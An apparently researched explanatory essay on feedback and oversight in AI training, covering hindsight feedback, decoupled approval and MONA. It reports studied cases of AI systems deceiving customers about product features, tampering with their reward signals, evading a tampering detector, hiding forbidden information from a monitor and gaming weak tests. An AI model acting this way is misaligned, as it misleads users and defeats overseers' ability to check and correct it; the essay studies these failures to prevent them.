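A single adviser can mislead judges more than the averages show. In 140 of Rahman's sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. When the adviser was right and the judge began with the wrong answer, 75% of judges changed to the right one. Many judges followed the adviser's argument in both cases, so the value of the help depended on whether the adviser was right. An ordinary chatbot is much like this adviser, since it argues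 for one conclusion and leaves the reviewer to find the objections.

The evidence for debate is encouraging but mixed. Carro's judges gained 16 points with debate, but they began below 50%, so guessing would also have raised their score, and only part of the gain is clearly due to better judgement. Jain and colleagues tested a form of debate as one of ten conditions and found that it neither helped nor harmed. Their raters read two opposing write-ups but couldn't question the writers, whereas Rahman's judges could question either side. Jain's raters could also research the sentence themselves, which may have left less for a debate to add. The quotations look like the better first choice where reviewers have good sources, and debate is more promising for claims that reviewers can't look up.

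Reviewers could also assess critiques instead of answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tried this on mathematics problems from China's university entrance exam. A small Qwen model answered the problems correctly 46.1% of the time. People reached 53.1% accuracy when they critiqued the model's answers and 56.3% when they critiqued its critiques. Reviewers' confidence generally rose as well, but confidence can rise without accuracy improving. In Rahman's study, mainstream judges who stayed wrong grew more confident after hearing a single adviser.

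Help designed for human reviewers may not work for AI graders. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but none of the three small open models improved significantly. A single adviser reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. A team that replaces human reviewers with a model has to test that help again with the model.

### How a model changes its reviewers

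Reviewers may see thousands of outputs from the same model, and the exposure can affect how they judge the next one. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, demonstrated this with a face-judging task. Participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but 50 people called 53% of all the sets more sad. An image-recognition program trained on their answers called 65% more sad.

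New participants then judged 300 sets with this program. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the program's also shifted toward sad. They had called 49.9% of sets sad before working with the program, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. Seeing other people's answers instead of the program's did not increase the bias.

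Judging faces for half a second is very different from checking a warranty, and an accurate program improved people's judgements. Still, the result exposes a weakness in the common precaution of asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance. But it only shields reviewers from the current advice, not from what they have absorbed from earlier advice, so a first answer isn't necessarily independent.

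For an independent comparison, the shop needs some reviewers who never see the assistant's verdicts. Each month, it can give both them and the assisted reviewers the same answers, already checked by the specialist, and compare their errors. With 200 judgements from each group, the difference between the two error rates has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the shop would probably detect a shift of 11 points but not one of 3. It should count errors in each direction separately, because a reviewer who has learnt to favour agreement may make no more errors overall.

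Training on checked examples, with an explanation of each mistake, gives reviewers a standard independent of the model. The examples should include well-written false answers and badly written true ones. If reviewers learn the job from the model's own output, they may come to treat its typical features as signs of a good answer.

Rotation limits exposure, but replacing reviewers loses their skill, and Jain's raters became much more accurate with practice. Moving reviewers between tasks is a better compromise than dismissing them. A reviewer could spend a few weeks with the assistant, then check answers using only primary sources. The monthly comparison would show whether the break was long enough.

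Glickman and Sharot's results also suggest a reason to make the original judgements less noisy. When they trained the program on correct labels with a 3% bias towards "sad", its own bias was 3%. When they added the same bias to random labels, the program called every set sad, because it had no other pattern to learn and the small bias was the best guide to the labels. By analogy, giving reviewers more time and better sources could reduce how much training enlarges their bias, even if the bias itself stays the same.

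### Recording disagreement

A majority vote amplifies a tendency that most reviewers share, and a reward model trained on the winning labels learns the larger bias. In the earlier example, 62% of reviewers prefer the answer that agrees with the customer, and training on individual votes gives a reward gap of 0.49. If five reviewers judge each pair independently and the team stores only the majority's choice, the agreeing answer wins about 72% of pairs and the gap rises to 0.93. If the team keeps only unanimous pairs, the gap rises to 2.45, five times the original.

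| What the team stores | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | 0.49 | 53% |
| Majority of five | 0.93 | 73% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 2.45 | 98% |

The last column assumes, as before, a base model that agrees 30% of the time and a β of 2. The reviewers and their opinions are the same in all three rows.

Voting can still improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read a debate, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Discussion among judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. In panels of identical AI judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. Reviewers should therefore record their judgements before they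 talk to each other, and the team should keep those first judgements even if a discussion follows.

Dropping items that reviewers disagree on is a common form of quality control. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five independent judgements of each item and excluded the item if even the three closest judgements differed by more than two points. Wide disagreement may mean that the task is a matter of taste or that someone missed something. A persuasive falsehood also divides reviewers, because only some notice the error, so this kind of filter can remove the examples most important for training the reward model.

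How to handle a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. If they disagree about whether the warranty covers water damage, someone should read the terms and correct the label, even if most reviewers chose the wrong answer. If they disagree about whether a reply is too blunt, there may be nothing to correct. *Tracing How Annotators Think* describes proposals to store such preferences as a distribution instead of a single winner, and to keep the annotators' reasons with them. A reason as short as "didn't check the terms" is often enough to distinguish a mistake from a difference in preference.

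Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a scientific paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original human reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The scores alone don't show whether the shared critique informed the four people or merely anchored them. A team should therefore record with each judgement whether the reviewer wrote the prompt, what evidence and AI advice they saw, and whether they judged before or after a discussion. Otherwise, the team can mistake opinions shaped by the same critique for independent ones.

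## Asking for feedback after the consequences are known

Search results and quotations help a reviewer check a claim about a warranty because the warranty's terms already exist. They help less with advice, because its value depends on what the user does next and how that turns out. A customer who rates a chatbot's recommendation at the end of the chat is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and much of what they know about the product came from the chatbot.

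Suppose the shop also sells televisions, and a customer needs one with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format. A television that has it is worth 1 to the customer, one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the customer puts the chance that a television has 8K at *q*, buying it looks worth

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1$$

A chatbot that raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.95 raises this forecast from 0 to 0.9 without changing the television. Training on ratings given at that moment rewards whatever raises *q*, and a false assurance can raise it as well as a true one. Once the customer has the television at home and knows what it can do, there is no forecast left for the assurance to affect. A rating given then is hindsight feedback, a judgement that the reviewer makes after seeing the output's consequences.

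*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a conversation's foresight value as the value the user expects from it when it ends, and proposes training on a hindsight value instead. The conversation influences what the user decides to do under either measure. However, the foresight value weights the possible results by the user's beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced, while the hindsight value weights them by probabilities that the chatbot's words can't change.

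A complete log would have shown the hidden errors in Lang and colleagues' installation example, but it wouldn't help here because the result doesn't exist yet.

### Simulating the outcome

Waiting for real results is slow, and a developer can hardly let people make bad purchases just to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the results, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation:

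1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying one of three products or none.
2. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, simulates the result of that decision without seeing the conversation.
3. The evaluator, who has seen the conversation, learns the simulated result and only then gives a rating.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings with PPO or DPO, as in ordinary RLHF.

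In one test case, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on offer had that resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while one trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none did.

Liang and colleagues score such cases with what they define as true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when an $800 television would have done gets 0.8. The false assurance about 8K pleases the customer but leads to a purchase that scores −1, whereas a customer told the truth is disappointed, buys nothing and gets 0. The false answer therefore gets the better rating if feedback is immediate, but the true one does if feedback comes after the outcome.

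### When the simulator makes mistakes

This works even if the simulator makes some errors. Suppose it wrongly reports 20% of the time that an ordinary television has 8K. A lie that leads to a purchase then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is less than the 0 for telling the truth. Lying scores higher than telling the truth only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. A more persuasive lie doesn't help, because the error rate stays at 20% whatever the chatbot tells the customer.

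The condition is that the world model's errors don't depend on the conversation. If reading the chatbot's assurance raises the world model's error rate to 70%, the lie scores 0.4, which is more than the truth scores. When the world model is a language model, the developer can meet the condition by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The same model may even serve as both chatbot and world model, as long as it makes its prediction without seeing the conversation.

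The chatbot can still earn undeserved ratings. It can't change the simulator's errors, but training can still reinforce behavior that benefits from them. If the simulator always leaves out short battery life, a policy that steers customers towards phones with poor batteries will score well without deceiving anyone about the result. The evaluator also remembers the conversation while rating it, so a charming manner may still raise the rating.

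How the developer trains the simulator affects the size of these errors. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a world model with nearly accurate probabilities, then trained it on comparisons of which of two outcomes was more realistic. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in the situation described, because the comparisons show which outcome is more plausible but not how often either happens. Training on observed outcomes moved at most 1.4 points. A shop would therefore do better to train its simulator on records of returns and repairs than on reviewers' sense of realism.

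Records are less reliable if past decisions depended on circumstances that also affected the results. *ProCause* (2025) evaluated simulators that estimate how a business process would have ended under a different decision, and found that their performance tended to fall as this confounding increased.

### Satisfaction and true utility in the experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers in three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each request offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The features were visible only to the chatbot, and some were unspecified even for it. Each task had 10,000 preferences for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 test cases.

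A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave all the training ratings instead of people. It played the customer, simulated the results and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. In the main condition, partial hindsight, the evaluator received information only about the product the customer had bought. The table gives the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

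| Algorithm | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Straight after the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Straight after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After a result from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight ratings, both rose. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast for restaurants and courses. The weaker simulator in the last row was Llama-2-7B itself, which predicted results less accurately than the larger model. Even so, utility stayed positive, which is consistent with the argument about independent errors.

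Hindsight training lowered the PPO chatbot's satisfaction score from 0.97 to 0.41, which is a drop from 4.9 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale. A manager who chose between the two PPO chatbots by their ratings would pick the one that leaves customers worse off.

Partial hindsight also allowed a subtler kind of deception. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models met the requirement, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot recommended the $950 machine as the only one that did, and the customer bought it. The customer would be satisfied in hindsight, because the racks do adjust and nothing in the outcome reveals that the cheaper machine had them too. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the evaluator receives full information about the options. This aligned satisfaction with utility,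 but real buyers rarely get that information.

### The test with people

To test this on real people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each person one shopping scenario. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on partial hindsight, both with DPO. Participants chose what to ask, read replies the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the regret rate was based on these returns.

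| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a survey at the end of the chat would have shown almost none of the difference between them. These early ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly for the other.

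The task suits the method unusually well because one requirement decides most of the outcome, participants learn within minutes whether the product meets it, and the true utility depends on the same fact. Participants did not spend their own money. Advice about a career or a quarrel can't be checked this way, and a simulator could easily miss what matters.

The evidence that the language model judges like a person is also limited. In ten scenarios, with 30 people per scenario, it preferred the same chatbot as the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But a judge that agreed with the majority in only three quarters of scenarios would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

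The effects spread beyond shopping, though unevenly. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots only on marketplace conversations, then tested them on general benchmarks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise fabricated answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before this training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight feedback. On TrustLLM's hallucination tasks, the average scores were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50, in the same order. Learning to describe products honestly apparently does little to stop a model from agreeing with users' opinions. The sycophancy measure, which records how far answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback.

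In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up from the same group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the damage from immediate feedback more closely. They reused the marketplace models and varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming the product had it rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% after. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same facts suggested that it had mainly become less likely to report the truth, rather than confused about it.

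Statements that were literally true but misleading also did more harm after this training. They were associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility before it and 0.89 afterwards. A reviewer who checks each sentence for accuracy would miss such statements, but a bad purchase reveals that they were misleading. However, the follow-up did not test hindsight training as a remedy, and no independent group appears to have replicated its benefit.

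### Collecting real outcomes

The abstract of an earlier version of *RLHS* attributes a benefit to delaying human feedback, even without simulation. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, make a broader case for judging by results in an essay excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They call it "human prejudgement" when an expert rates an action before seeing its consequences, and argue that this limits what a system can learn because experts won't reward a good strategy that they fail to appreciate. By their standard, someone's report that a cake was tasty would count as judging by results, because that person has eaten it. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disputes their further claim that it is straightforward to make powerful AI systems care about human welfare.

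The shop could email customers a month after each chat and ask how things turned out. Suppose 10,000 customers bought something on the chatbot's advice and 2,000 of the purchases went wrong. If 10% of the disappointed customers reply but only 3% of the satisfied ones, the shop gets 200 complaints and 240 good reports. It would conclude that 45% of purchases had failed, when the true figure is 20%. The shop could reduce this bias by paying a random sample of customers to reply, or by using records that don't depend on replies, such as returns.

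Customers who bought nothing are harder to include. If the chatbot honestly tells someone that no television has 8K and they leave, the shop has no purchase to ask about. If rewards were based only on purchases, the chatbot would get no credit for the most useful answer. The developer has to assign a value to leaving, which Liang and colleagues set at 0.

Each customer also experiences the result of only one answer, whereas the simulated evaluators compared two conversations about the same request. The developer therefore has to compare different customers, whose situations differ in ways unrelated to the chatbot. People with water-damaged phones tend to end up less happy than people with cracked screens, whatever advice they get. If the chatbot gives its most cautious answers to the first group, caution will be correlated with bad outcomes, and training on the raw outcomes will discourage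 caution.

Random assignment solves this problem. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a design for comparing models on ordinary ratings. Two models each prepare a response to the same prompt, and the system sends one at random. The user rates only that response, and the developer records both. The shop could use the same design but ask for the rating a month later. Because each user's response is chosen at random, a consistent difference in outcomes must come from the responses.

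A trial by the UK AI Security Institute shows that researchers can collect delayed outcomes, but that these may reveal little. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later, a higher rate than a shop could expect from writing to its customers. Among those who had discussed a problem, about 76% reported following the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

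Without the control group, the researchers might have attributed any change in people's well-being to the advice. They also needed the control group to interpret how many people said they followed the advice, since about 60% of the hobby group also reported following advice from their chat. If most advice makes no measurable difference to a user's life, a reward based on well-being will be mostly noise.

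Repeated use can also change ratings. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, and the chatbot either did or didn't use personal information about them. How competent, useful and close it seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it used this information. Developers who collect ratings over weeks should therefore compare users who have had the same number of conversations, or they may mistake growing familiarity for better advice.

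### How long to wait

Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a rating can miss if the evaluator sees only the first *N* periods after a decision. Let γ be the discount factor, which makes each period count for less than the one before, and let *r* be the reward in a single period. The comparison between two policies is then off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

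With weekly periods, a γ of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, two policies can differ by up to 20 in total. In the worst case, a rating after four weeks leaves out 11.8 of that, a rating after half a year 1.2, and a rating after a year less than 0.1. The right delay depends on when the consequences that matter usually arrive. A customer sees a television's resolution on the first evening, so a week's delay is enough to judge it, but a fault in the power supply may take two years to appear.

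Feedback collected after a long delay may apply to an outdated model. GPT-4o had a major update about every ten weeks in its first year, so a rating collected after six months would describe a version at least two updates old. Longer delays also mean fewer replies and more time for other events to affect the result.

Even so, a few delayed ratings can be more useful than many immediate ones. The share of satisfied customers has a standard error of at most 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 immediate ratings and 2.5 points with 400 delayed ones. But if the chatbot's assurances inflate immediate satisfaction by 20 points, collecting more immediate ratings won't remove that error. Like the warranty specialist's checks, 400 delayed ratings from a random sample are more useful for a held-out evaluation than for training. They can also be used to check a simulator's predictions, and if those are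 accurate, the simulator can generate enough hindsight feedback for training.

Some consequences appear within seconds. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as hindsight. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets something else and complains. The method adds the complaint to the prompt and recalculates how probable each word of the original answer would have been. Training then discourages words that became less probable and reinforces words that became more probable. This can correct a misread instruction, but it may not catch a welcome falsehood about 8K, because the customer will probably reply with thanks. If a user objects to a correct answer, the same calculation could also teach the model to back down. Coding assistants have a more reliable signal, because software can record whether an edit is still in the program weeks later.

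### Outcomes that users misjudge

Users who know what happened can't always tell whether the advice was good. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) asked 64 people to play investors with set preferences and discuss individual shares with a language model. A financial expert had scored how well each share suited each investor. Participants were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser and trusted it more emotionally, although its advice was worse.

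They gave these ratings before any investment could pay off, but waiting a year might not have corrected them. If the adviser steers a cautious investor into a risky share, the investor may make money by luck and be delighted. Another investor may get suitable advice and lose money in a falling market. Averaging over many investors removes luck that affects each one separately, but a rising market makes risky advice look good to everyone. In such fields, an expert's assessment of whether the advice suited the client is a better basis for the reward than the client's opinion of the result.

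Personal advice has a similar problem. If a chatbot persuades a user that a friend was at fault, the user may, months later, see the end of the friendship as proof that the chatbot was right. The user knows the real outcome but interprets it through the original conversation, so the chatbot still influences the rating. Narrower questions may help, such as whether the two are still in contact or whether either has apologised.

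Feedback given in hindsight also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo. If an assistant is about to delete a customer's records or send a payment, a person has to approve it first.

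## Keeping an action from influencing its own approval

A manager who has to approve each payment can stop a wrong one before the money leaves. Requiring approval first also protects the manager's judgement, because an action that hasn't happened yet can't have changed that judgement. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an assistant that sends messages, issues refunds and edits files can influence its ratings through its actions as well as its words.

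Suppose the shop lets an assistant handle complaints and trains it on the score each customer gives afterwards. The assistant can influence the customer, for example by sending a $20 voucher just before the survey. It can change the record by marking a complaint as resolved or removing a failed refund from the log. If it has access to the survey software, it can change the score itself. Researchers call this tampering, and the assistant can learn to do it without planning to. If it clears a log by accident and a high score follows, training makes clearing the log more likely, just as it would reinforce good service.

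### Approval before the action

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to describe an action and carry it out only after a reviewer has scored it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Because the reviewer gives the score used for training before the action happens, an action that tampers with the survey can't change its own score. The reviewer can also block an action that scores too low.

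The reviewer has to see the action itself, such as the exact command or the full text of a message. If the assistant writes its own summary, it could describe deleting complaints as "tidy up the complaints folder", and the reviewer would have approved only the description.

Uesato and colleagues consider the procedure impractical because a person has to respond at every step. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had a similar problem because by default it asked permission before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the requests also led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

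According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic cites these results as a reason to replace the requests with that check, which is its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs.

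Late in a session, the testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, close to the 97% approval rate of real users across all commands. Such clicks would be a poor reward as well as a weak safeguard, because they would barely distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, which suggests that people look harder at larger decisions. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger. Still, the shop would do better to ask people to approve plans and the few irreversible steps than to approve every command.

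### Judging the action instead of the outcome

The main training methods for this problem build on approval-directed agents, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action its human operator would, on reflection, consider good. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever leads to the best-scoring outcome. If the goal is a high survey score, altering the survey is an effective way to get it, but no manager who thought about it would approve.

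An approval score is supposed to reflect an action's long-term consequences, as far as the reviewer can foresee them. Developers can therefore train the agent on each action's own approval, without adding the rewards of later steps. Researchers call this myopic, or short-sighted, optimisation. Its drawback is that the agent will pass over good actions whose merit the reviewer can't see.

### Decoupled approval

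Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wanted the protection of advance approval without making the agent wait for a person. In decoupled approval, the reviewer judges a different action from the one the agent takes:

1. The policy samples an action *a* to take and, independently and from the same probabilities, an action *k* to ask about.
2. The agent carries out *a*, while the reviewer only considers *k*.
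3. The training software receives the reviewer's score for *k*, including any distortion that *a* has caused.
4. Training makes *k* more or less probable according to that score and learns nothing directly from *a*.

The update to the policy's internal weights θ is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\, \tilde{d}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the current situation, α sets the size of the update, and $\tilde{d}$ is the score as received. The last term is the direction of change that makes *k* more probable. If *k* always equaled *a*, this would be ordinary training on approval.

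In this illustrative example, an honest action has a true approval of 1. A tampering action has a true approval of 0 but adds 5 to any score given next. The table shows the four possible training scores.

| Action taken | Score if asked about the honest action | Score if asked about the tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary training always collects feedback on the action taken, so it compares 1 with 5 and reinforces tampering. Decoupled training covers all four combinations of action taken and action rated. If the policy chooses each action half the time, the honest action scores an average of (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 and the tampering action (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so training reinforces honesty. The difference of 1 equals the true difference in approval and stays the same however often the policy tampers. If it tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 5.5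 and 4.5.

The general proof is short. Let *c* be the distortion, which depends on the action taken but not on the action asked about. Its average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

The average of the product splits into two averages because the policy samples *a* and *k* independently. The second average is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to one, so a push that is equally strong for every action has no net effect. The reviewer doesn't need to notice the tampering, or even know that it is possible.

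The offset cancels only on average. A single comparison can still be misleading, because a tampering action followed by a question about tampering scores 5, while an honest action followed by a question about honesty scores 1. Training needs enough samples for these chance differences to average out.

Uesato and colleagues prove the result for a fixed amount added to every score, and other distortions weaken it. Suppose tampering replaced every score with a 5 instead of adding 5. Under a policy that chooses both actions equally often, the honest action would average 3 and the tampering action 2.5. The honest action would still score higher, but by half as much, and the gap would shrink towards zero as the agent tampered more often.

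### Results in a simulated world

REALab is a 3D simulation in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes each feedback score, so the agent can change its score by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score read from the blocks ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

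| What training used | Episodes with tampering | Average true points |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
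| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates how good each action is and favours the best, while policy gradient is the update rule above. The agent in the last row is the benchmark. It had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradient tampered no more often.

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The agent trained on approval of its own actions gathered apples as intended and tampered only when it came across the blocks. It had no incentive to seek them out, because later rewards didn't count. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

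Penalising tampering may teach an agent to evade the detector. In a check on a separate agent, the detector had caught every episode with tampering. But when the researchers trained an agent against it, the agent learnt to spin between the blocks and move each one a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. A developer could use an automated check like Anthropic's as a gate for the same assistant without this risk, as long as its alarms don't also affect the reward.

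These results are a proof of concept. They are averages of only two training runs, and the agents that learnt from approval needed about 100 million steps. That approval came from a program trained on the true rewards, and people couldn't give as many judgements or such accurate ones. People would also find decoupled questions harder, because they would have to imagine the consequences of an action that the agent hadn't taken. *REALab* (2020), which describes the simulation, adds that its blocks are less closely tied to the task than human interaction is in the real world, so tampering is less likely in the simulation.

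### When an action raises only its own score

The proof fails if the distortion depends on the action the reviewer is asked about. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises the score specifically for questions about itself. They suspect that decoupled approval can tolerate such actions if the policy rarely chooses them, but they haven't proved it.

Decoupled training doesn't protect against flattery or persuasion in chat, because the reviewer has to read an answer to judge it and can be swayed by reading it. Suppose a correction has a true approval of 1 and a flattering answer has 0, but anyone who reads the flattering answer scores it 5 points too high. Decoupled training then compares 1 with 5, just as ordinary training does, even if a different answer is sent. Deleting a log is different because the reviewer can judge the proposal while the log is still intact.

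For the shop's assistant, decoupling would cancel the effect of a voucher that makes a customer more generous about everything, but not the effect of an apology so charming that the customer overlooks the missing refund.

A model can also skew the preference data without altering the recorded feedback, because the data is made up of its own answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to mention "AI" in its better answers. A language model then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The rankings didn't include the reasons an answer won, and training on them raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. Decoupled approval wouldn't prevent this, since the answers submitted for approval come from the same policy.

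### MONA

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, keeps the part of the method that did most of the work in REALab. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind, apply it to tasks with several steps, where an early step can set up a reward for a later one. They call the source of the approval the overseer, which can be a person, a model or a written rule. Ordinary training credits a step with its own reward and a discounted share of everything that follows. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and the overseer's approval of that step:

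$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{\text{immediate}}_t + r^{\text{approval}}_t$$

Suppose the shop's assistant can redirect the survey in one step so that the next step scores 5 points too high. Redirecting has a true approval of 0, and a step of honest work has 1. Without discounting, ordinary training adds the next step's score to the first, so redirecting and then working honestly earns the redirection 0 + (1 + 5) = 6, while an honest first step earns 1 + 1 = 2. Under MONA, each step earns only its own approval, so the redirection gets 0 and the honest step gets 1. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the redirection as tampering, as long as the overseer sees no benefit in it.

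Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments, using the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learnt to write correct tests that trivial code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

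In the loan environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. It had learnt to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. The summary for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 described the debt burden as very low, while the one for an English applicant with the same figures included a warning that little money was left over. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and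 changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its accuracy.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera then ends the episode. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. After ordinary training, the agent used this trick in 91.5% of episodes. With MONA, it did so in 0% of episodes and did the task as intended in 99.9%. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) extracted these rates from the data that Farquhar's team released.

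### The cost in performance

A MONA agent learns only strategies whose steps look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate what it can miss with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have rejected it, so MONA would probably never have taught it. In Go, missing such a move would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is an imperfect measure, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer can't tell which.

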